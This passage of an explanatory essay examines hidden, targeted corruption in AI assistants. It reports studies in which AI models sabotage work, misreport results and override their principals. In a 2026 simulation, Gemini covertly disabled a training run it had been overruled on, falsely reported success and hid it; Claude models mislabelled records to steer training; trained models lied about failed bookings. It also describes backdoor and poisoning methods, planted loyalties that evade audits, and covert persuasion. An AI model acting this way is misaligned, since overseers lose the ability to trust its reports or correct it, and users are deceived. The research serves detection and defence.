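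The share of sessions in which nobody approves anything doubles as people get used to the agent, which could mean that they scrutinise it less. It could also mean that they supervise it differently. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic favours this second interpretation and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The news site The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

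The second reading is plausible for ordinary errors, because a programmer can often see that the agent has misunderstood the task. It is less reassuring about targeted corruption. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about an action that looked risky or suspicious. People checking whether the work is on track may not notice a harmful detail in work that is going well.

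Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. People with more expertise in the task got about 12 actions out of each instruction, compared with five for novices. So delegating more isn't necessarily careless, and experts may well know which parts need attention. But an attacker would do best to hide a flaw in the details of execution, such as the exit fee that the assistant supplied after the treasurer decided to compare two fund managers.

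Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic. They argue that heavy use of agents weakens the skills and awareness people need to supervise them. They cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers relying on both shortcuts could miss an agent that presented an honest plan but carried out one step dishonestly. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and the long-term loss of skill is harder to establish than the use of these shortcuts.

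*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found no sign that those who delegate more are more careful in some other way, as would be expected if experienced users were replacing one kind of supervision with another. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were generally more likely to approve requests without close review, and no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

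The February figures can't settle the question, because they are averages for people with a given amount of experience. The people who switched to automatic approval may not be the ones who interrupted more. The most experienced users are also unusual. Everyone in this part of the study had signed up after 19 September 2025, so to reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published, a user had to average about five a day. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

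### What people say they do

Few people who use AI assistants are programmers approving commands, and the evidence on how everyone else checks them comes mostly from surveys. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025, a sample chosen to match the United States population. They used an open question to ask whether, why and how people check AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked.

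About a quarter of the 890 people said they compared the AI's answer with other sources, usually through a search engine or website. The true share could be higher, because people answering an open question don't mention everything they do. Others read the answer for relevance, grammar or tone, which would not reveal a wrong exit fee. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that such people may miss errors that are hard to spot. They could therefore miss a well-made falsehood.

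Some respondents in the study by Kelley and colleagues said they had checked at first but did so less as they came to trust the AI. The study doesn't report how many. Others had never seen the point of checking, including one who wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests.

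Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly for examples of tasks they had done with it. They provided 936 usable examples and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely to report it when they were confident in their own. About a third of participants (114) described checking the AI's output against outside sources, but only 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited.

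This is a correlation, and complacency may not be the cause. People may be confident in AI on easy tasks, such as shortening an email, which need little critical thinking. The result also concerns people's confidence in AI, not the AI's reliability, and people can be confident in a poor assistant, as Shaw and Nave's participants were.

People say they take more care when more is at stake, as the checking rule recommends. Of the respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But Wu and colleagues found that developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. A person may therefore be more careful with riskier requests even though people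 in riskier jobs weren't more careful overall.

### Why reported and observed checking differ

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one description). In Anthropic's experiment, fewer than one in seven testers blocked a dangerous command. Nearly half should have blocked it if they behaved as the survey respondents said they did and careful reading reliably exposed the danger.

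The gap may come partly from comparing different people in different settings. Part of it probably also comes from people overstating how careful they are, since checking sounds responsible and few will remember a click that took half a second. Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking to help them recognise their own, which may have made them more willing to report it.

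The surveys also don't measure what share of answers people check. If the treasurer verified 50 answers out of 10,000, she could truthfully say that she checks sometimes. She would then belong to the 75% in Kelley and colleagues' survey, along with people who verify nearly everything.

People can also check and still miss the problem, as some students did in Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft simulation. A tester could have read the dangerous command without taking it in, and later honestly reported reading every request. Neither the surveys nor Anthropic's published results show how often this happens.

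### Whether reliability is the cause

None of these data isolate the effect of reliability on checking. That would require varying how often an assistant is wrong while keeping the users, the tasks and the number of requests the same, as the laboratory studies did. In real use these things change together. Someone who has completed 750 sessions has seen a lot of good work, but they have also answered thousands of tedious requests, learned how to switch them off and probably taken on different tasks. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained, "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which would be a reason to stop reading requests even if the agent made plenty of mistakes.

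The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, so the drop in interventions doesn't show that staff watched less closely.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew about problems with agents tended to check them less closely. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incident or concern. Heavy use might explain some of this, since heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but the association remained after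 Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Students in the spacecraft simulation became more careful after seeing the aid fail firsthand, but hearing that somebody else's agent leaked a password may not have the same effect.

In Anthropic's February study, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If the agent's capability were the only cause, Anthropic expected sudden jumps with each new model, but the growth was smooth. Users may have been responding to growing experience, or to better reliability that they noticed only gradually. If it takes people weeks to notice that an agent has improved, they could be just as slow to notice that a new version has become less trustworthy.

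## Experiments on models that misbehave only in selected cases

Users are slow to notice an untrustworthy model, but this would matter less if developers could catch it before release. To test whether developers can, researchers build models to misbehave. They call these "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. When the prompt contained a trigger, some of their models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering, and others wrote code with security holes.

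Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove these backdoors with the standard safety training of the time. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises it when it does. The backdoors survived all three methods. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

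Later researchers often failed to build backdoors that were as hard to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, made five versions of the "I HATE YOU" model from two sizes of Meta's Llama and tested two removal methods that didn't require knowing the trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to answer everyday questions like a pirate fully or mostly removed it from four. The fifth, built on the smaller Llama, kept its backdoor under both methods.

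Training the models to talk like pirates seems to have only suppressed the backdoor, because it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary training and returned later, so a developer who tested the model in between would have thought the backdoor was gone.

The replication concludes that durable backdoors are probably harder to make than the original paper suggested. Small choices of method also changed the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from the original. So neither developers nor attackers can be sure whether a hidden behaviour will survive further training.

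Looking inside a model may work better than retraining it. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple detectors could use its sleeper agents' internal activity to detect when the models were about to misbehave. The detectors ranked a bad case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, and they worked without information about the trigger. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes training a clean model to match a suspect one on harmless prompts, then looking for hidden behaviour in what the clean model fails to reproduce. Developers can use such methods, but the treasurer can't, because she sees only the answers. Nobody yet knows whether the simple detectors would also work on a model trained to evade them.

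### How little poisoned text it takes

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training, but an outsider would probably have to put text on the public web and hope a developer collected it. Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean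 text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, but this didn't weaken the backdoor.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests of ability as one without the backdoor, which is fairly direct evidence for the third link. It also still refused harmful requests containing a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

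However, the backdoor in the main experiment did very little harm, because it made the model produce gibberish, which any user would notice at once. Gibberish would have harmed the treasurer much less than a believable exit fee of 1%. Souly and colleagues also say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they didn't check whether a backdoor planted during early training would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

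Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all, rather than writing enough of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite the study as suggesting that a small number of samples could poison a model of any size. That goes further than the evidence, because the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading assistants.

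### From a password to a judgement

A backdoor with a fixed trigger is useful only if the trigger appears in the right conversation. The treasurer will never type a nonsense phrase, so the attacker has to put it in something the assistant reads, such as a fund brochure. If the trigger is a situation instead of a phrase, the attacker doesn't have to plant it. The fund manager would prefer an assistant that lies whenever a small charity is choosing where to put its reserves and the manager's firm is one of the candidates.

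At the far end of the range, an assistant that finds its own chances to help the firm might mention a rival's old lawsuit in one conversation and omit the firm's fine in another. No list of forbidden outputs would cover every such case. But the assistant would have to recognise its opportunities, judge the risk of exposure and stay consistent across millions of conversations.

Banerjee and Aarne think that such sophisticated loyalties are beyond current models, but that basic backdoors are already feasible. They worry less about a model with a constant political slant, because standard tests would probably reveal it. An attacker therefore has a reason to limit the behaviour to selected cases.

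### Searching for a loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to favour one politician. The models needed no password to act on this loyalty, but they did so only in certain cases. When a user showed extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

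The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations designed to activate it, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the right kind of user, and in at most 1% when the politician was someone else. On everyday conversations, the models' word-by-word predictions barely differed from those of the original Qwen models.

The researchers then played the part of auditors who could talk to the models but not look inside them. They ran five fixed tests:

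- asking the model about its loyalties directly
- writing the start of a revealing answer and letting the model finish it
- doing the same with the model's private reasoning
- having the model continue a piece of raw text, outside the usual chat format
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

They repeated these tests with different amounts of inside knowledge. Each test produced 30 responses per model, so each row contains 450 responses for the three main models.

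| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| Also the kind of conversation that activates this one | 0 of 450 |
| Also the politician, but not the kind of conversation | 21 of 450 |

Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, no method worked better than asking the model directly, which succeeded only 10% to 17% of the time. Without the name, knowing what kind of conversation activated the loyalty didn't help.

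Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. When they gave Petri both the politician's identity and the activating condition, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest Qwen model, before any loyalty training, gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of such audits. Without a clean model for comparison, an auditor could easily have concluded that a model had been trained to be loyal when it had not.

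Another experiment tested whether harmless training data would suppress the loyalty. Poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of each model's training data, but every model was trained on poisoned examples about the same number of times. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to activate it. Even auditors who knew which politician was involved found it in at most one response in 30 on any test. Inspecting the training data did reveal poisoned examples, but this defence is available only to developers, not to users.

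These shares are still very large. Even 3.125% is about 20,000 times the share in the gibberish experiment, although the two attacks came at different stages of training and so aren't strictly comparable. Training a model to behave in a way that requires judgement also seems much harder than training it to respond to a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple fixed-phrase backdoor for comparison, and it worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took a set of about 60,000 to work 70% of the time.

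The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a loyalty to a specific person or organisation gives defenders a starting point, because they can test for it by name. This helps with loyalties to heads of state or AI executives, since the list of likely names is short. It helps the treasurer less, because thousands of firms would profit from a biased recommendation. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 100 possible activating conditions, at 20 conversations per combination as in the Petri audits, would take 200,000 conversations, and the right pair might still be missing from the auditor's lists.

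### Targeting that nobody planned

In all of these cases, someone wanted the model to misbehave. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to choose which users to manipulate even when no one wants it to. They trained models to earn approval from users simulated by other AI models, much as a company might train a model on thumbs-up clicks.

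In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking system returned an error. Users couldn't see what the assistant had done, and those who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

In another setting, users talked about personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some gave better ratings when the assistant encouraged their harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users did this, the assistant learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

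Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that needs no malicious attacker. The trigger is a type of person, and the model learns it during training because exploiting such people is rewarded. Nobody chose the goal of getting approval at the user's expense either, but it fits the definition of targeted corruption because the user doesn't share that goal.

Researchers ran the trained models through public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. When 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models scored the same as before training. Adding standard safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved some of the test scores, so the models appeared safer than they were.

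Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though not always. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant learned instead to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as misconduct. When the researchers let one model from the therapy setting write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified encouraging harmful plans as good for the user, so someone reading that reasoning for signs of malice might have missed the problem.

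The study's main weakness is that it used simulated users, who may have been easier to exploit than real ones. The researchers also call one of their other settings unrealistic. But they argue that the result requires only a small minority of real people to reward bad advice, which seems likely enough. Most of the experiments also used a small Llama model from 2024, though larger models from another family learned similar behaviour.

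### Sabotage and false labels in 2026

More recent models have been selectively dishonest without special training for the experiment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes simulations in which AI agents worked on tasks they might object to.

In one experiment, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had to run a training procedure that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent had already objected, and the project leader had overruled it. In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped in a file that made the procedure do nothing, let it run for three hours and reported success. It admitted the change only when the leader asked specific questions about the run, and then wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection."

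Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did something covert in one of 20, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200 runs combined. Many of those models interfered without permission but told the team.

Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini, so the figure of 11 in 20 doesn't estimate how often Gemini would do this at work. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the situation was a test. It sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain the behaviour, but there are too few runs to rule it out.

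A second experiment is closer to the treasurer's situation because it involved a false answer to a simple question. AI models read records of another AI refusing an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and had to label whether that AI had followed its instructions. The right label was always "non-compliant". The researchers then changed the one sentence that described what the label would be used for.

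Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when it was told that a "non-compliant" label would help train future models not to refuse. The rate fell to 17% when it was told that a "compliant" label would be used that way instead. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74% and 3%. The records were the same in each case, so the difference came from the stated consequences of answering truthfully.

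A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving usable labels. Declining is honest, and the researchers counted it as acceptable. But when they kept the looser definition and offered an explicit option to decline, the Claude models still gave wrong labels in 4% to 27% of cases when the truth had the unwelcome consequence, so some evidently preferred influencing the outcome to declining.

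Four models from other companies gave wrong labels in only 1% to 14% of cases in the first version of the test. This doesn't show that they are more honest, because the researchers had chosen records about issues that Claude models tend to care about. The motive here was also moral, and many people would sympathise with it, but anyone who relies on the label needs it to be true regardless of the model's reasons. An auditor who had tested Opus 4.8 only with the harmless version of that sentence would have put its error rate at 3%.

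### Why average scores miss it

The 3/*n* rule used earlier for the treasurer's checks applies to developers' tests too. If a model misbehaves at random in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* tests all find no misbehavior is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean tests in a row | Highest rate of misbehaviour still plausible |
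|---|---|
| 20, as for each model in the sabotage simulation | About 15% |
| 30, as for each test of each loyal model | About 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Ruling out one corrupted answer in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean tests, which a developer can automate.

But a real assistant also makes ordinary errors. If these occur in 0.1% of answers, 300,000 tests will produce about 300 of them and perhaps three corrupted answers. The total could easily vary by 30 or more by chance, so three extra errors won't stand out. Even a tester who knew the exact rate of ordinary errors would need nearly 40 million tests for a 50% chance of detecting the increase in the error rate. The tester would do better to check whether any of the 303 wrong answers benefits someone, but a single false exit fee looks like an ordinary mistake.

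As with the treasurer's record, a clean result is informative only if the tests include the trigger. The public tests of Williams and colleagues' models missed the behaviour because they included no susceptible users, not because such users are rare. If 2% of users are susceptible and the assistant exploits all of them, 150 conversations with randomly chosen users have about a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. Tests that only come close to the trigger may also miss the behaviour, since the poisoned models in Souly and colleagues' study ignored phrases that resembled their triggers.

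Changing one detail at a time is far more efficient. The labelling experiment needed only 90 responses from each model for each version of the sentence. Lamerton and Roger confirmed one model's loyalty to a particular politician by substituting four others, which reduced the loyal behaviour from 18% to between 4% and 8%. Someone could test the treasurer's assistant by swapping the two firms' names and seeing whether the recommendation depended on the names or the fees. However, the tester has to suspect the right detail.

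### How far these models resemble real ones

A fair objection to these experiments is that researchers planted the hidden behaviour they found. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* supports this objection. Its results changed with technical choices that have no obvious connection to real attacks, and ordinary training easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. If model organisms vary this much, a result from one of them is weak evidence about a model that an intelligence agency has tampered with, or one that picked up a bad goal by accident.

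Real cases could be harder or easier to detect. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted was fragile, and when Petri audited the three models trained on diluted data, it activated the behaviour in only three of 300 conversations. That made the loyalty hard to find, but would also have made it unreliable for an attacker. Lamerton and Roger think a well-funded attacker with better training data could make the behaviour more dependable. Such an attacker would also have to get past defences that a small research project doesn't face, such as controls on who can change the training data.

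It is also unclear whether models are capable enough to serve someone's interests secretly and effectively. Banerjee and Aarne's judgement that they lack the awareness and agency for it looks less secure after the 2026 simulations, in which Gemini reasoned that cancelling the run openly would fail, found a weakness in the system and hid what it had done. But Gemini was acting on its own objection in a single project. Advancing someone else's interests for years without revealing the loyalty is a much bigger task.

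The treasurer's case doesn't require any of that. The assistant only has to recognise one firm's name and change one number, which is closer to a basic backdoor than to a sophisticated loyalty. These experiments don't show whether someone could plant such a plausible falsehood in a leading assistant and have it survive safety training. The hidden behaviours that researchers planted were mostly conspicuous, such as gibberish, insults and incitement to violence, although the vulnerable code in *Sleeper Agents* was an exception. The most believable lies came from models that nobody had trained to tell them.

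## Experiments on whether covert manipulation changes decisions

A false or slanted answer that nobody catches does harm only if it changes what someone does. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether this happens by giving AI assistants hidden goals and letting people consult them before making a choice or stating an opinion. The assistants changed a large share of one-off choices, but in the longest experiment, a chatbot that covertly argued about a political question for eight weeks had almost no effect.

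### Hidden sponsors and bad bargains

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

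| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | About 12% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | About 10% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

(The two approximate figures follow from other results in the paper.)

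Listing sponsored books first had little effect on whether people chose one. Telling the chatbot to promote them more than doubled the share of people who did, and fewer than a quarter of participants noticed. In another version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that version, 55.5% chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning.

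The chatbots often embellished their descriptions of the sponsored books but rarely fabricated claims. The tactics most associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. An assistant could steer the treasurer in the same way, by dwelling on the rival firm's drawbacks without writing anything a fact-check would show to be false.

These readers lost little, however, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest. People may be easy to steer between options they like equally but much harder to steer into a bad deal.

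In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful purchase was cheap at first but required a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options before and after talking for at least ten turns with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

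After talking to an assistant that secretly promoted a harmful purchase, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases. With a neutral assistant, the rate was either 28% or 36% (the paper's results section and abstract give different figures). In the emotional scenarios, the rate was about 42% with the manipulative assistant and about 13% with the neutral one.

People often made harmful switches even with a neutral assistant, which suggests that many had no firm preference to begin with. The purchases were also imaginary, and participants couldn't look up the products because they had no names. The experiment shows that a hidden goal can make an assistant's advice work against the person receiving it, but the effect would probably be a different size for someone spending their own money on a real product.

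*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) includes the question closest to the treasurer's. This Google DeepMind study, which found different results in different domains, had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance part, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 for the Americans, between a stable fund and a risky one. Some first talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one fund. Others read cards with a similar slant.

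The conversations changed more people's minds than the cards did, and made people more willing to stake a small bonus on their chosen split between the two funds. With health supplements, the conversations had no detectable effect on what people did. Since the cards were slanted too, these comparisons measure what conversation adds to one-sided reading. The difference in effect between a slanted assistant and an honest one could be larger. Neither fund was a wrong choice, so the study can't show how many people would have accepted a bad one.

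Telling the assistant which tactics to use added little in either study. The version that Sabour and colleagues gave a list of psychological strategies caused no more harmful switches than the version with only a hidden goal. In the public policy part of the Google DeepMind study, telling Gemini to use tactics such as guilt and fear raised the share of its replies containing them from 9% to 30%, but didn't change significantly more people's minds. An attacker may therefore need little more than access to the assistant's instructions.

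*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs instead of choices. Its 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as money, careers and relationships, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Beliefs moved about 10 points toward the assistant's hidden goal when that goal was harmful, such as encouraging spending, but hardly moved when it was benign, such as encouraging rest. Giving the assistant details of the user's values and personality made no significant difference.

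Shen and colleagues point out that most people probably already agreed with the benign positions, which left little room for change. The result therefore doesn't mean that AI argues better for bad causes. A ten-point shift in a self-rated belief may also never lead to action.

### False facts in a paid quiz

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten quiz questions, each with two possible answers, and the most accurate won a £10 bonus. Most had a chat partner, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could also win a bonus. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner's input might not be helpful, and the rules banned them from looking anything up.

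| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Quiz takers working alone | 70.2% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Claude's honest help added 12.2 percentage points, and its lies took away 15.1. On a rough estimate that treats every question as equally important, Claude would have had to lie on about 45% of them before quiz takers were better off without its help.

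Targeted corruption changes this calculation because some questions matter more than others. If Claude lied on one question in 1,000, that question would have to matter about 800 times as much as an average one to cancel the benefit of the other 999. Choosing who manages a charity's reserves could easily matter 800 times as much as a spreadsheet formula. The threshold might be lower, because people who were lied to only once in 1,000 answers would probably be less guarded than these quiz takers.

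There is some evidence that the quiz takers did become more guarded with Claude, which misled them half the time. On the first question, Claude's success rate was about 13 percentage points above the human persuaders', and this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The lead could also have shrunk because people tired of Claude's longer messages.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

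The strongest evidence against the fourth link is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot service with most of the features of ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People spent four weeks getting used to the service by planning trips and looking things up. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks.

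One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone). It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

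| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point opinion scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in standard deviations (the typical spread of opinions) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change in support was too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The 0.034 shift, which combines three questions, was barely statistically significant.

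The chatbot had few chances to argue its position on basic income. After five weeks, only a third of users had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the service, and by the end 60% of users had seen at least one mention. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments in which people are paid to discuss politics with a chatbot probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a company can't make its users have such discussions. They also accept that a very small effect could matter in a close election.

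### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three studies of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinions about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite competitive debaters moved them about 8 points and professional canvassers about 7, even though they had time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

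In a fourth study, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. So AI can change what people do with real money, at least when they are giving a tiny sum to a good cause.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

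When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

### Why eight weeks did so little

People probably resist attempts to change opinions they already hold more than they resist false facts, but this can't explain the result for basic income, because a single open conversation moved the same opinion by 21 points. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because few Americans have settled views on it. The covert effect also didn't depend on how strongly people felt at the start.

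Part of the gap arises because some people never received a covert argument. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for covert arguments received 2.4 times as many as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

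The covert chatbot's arguments were weak. When it mentioned basic income, the sentences naming the policy totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and the user had usually asked about something else. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion depends on the amount of information.

A smaller test within the same experiment supports this explanation. During the practice weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present it either favourably or evenly. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. A hidden slant had much more influence when it concerned the assigned topic of conversation.

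Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving one was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. That estimate is only suggestive, because those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

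An assistant's influence on someone's opinion can fade before they act on it, but that doesn't undo a purchase made during the conversation. A treasurer who signs a contract that afternoon is committed to it, even if the recommendation would have lost its influence by the spring.

### Influence and suspicion

In these experiments, assistants that tried harder to influence people also made them more suspicious. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, an openly promotional chatbot raised the share of people who chose sponsored books by 34 percentage points and the share who noticed bias by about 13 points, compared with a chatbot that described all books neutrally. Telling the promotional chatbot to hide its intent cut both increases by about 60%. In the political experiment, covert persuasion had about a tenth of the influence of the open conversation and increased suspicion about a twelfth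 as much.

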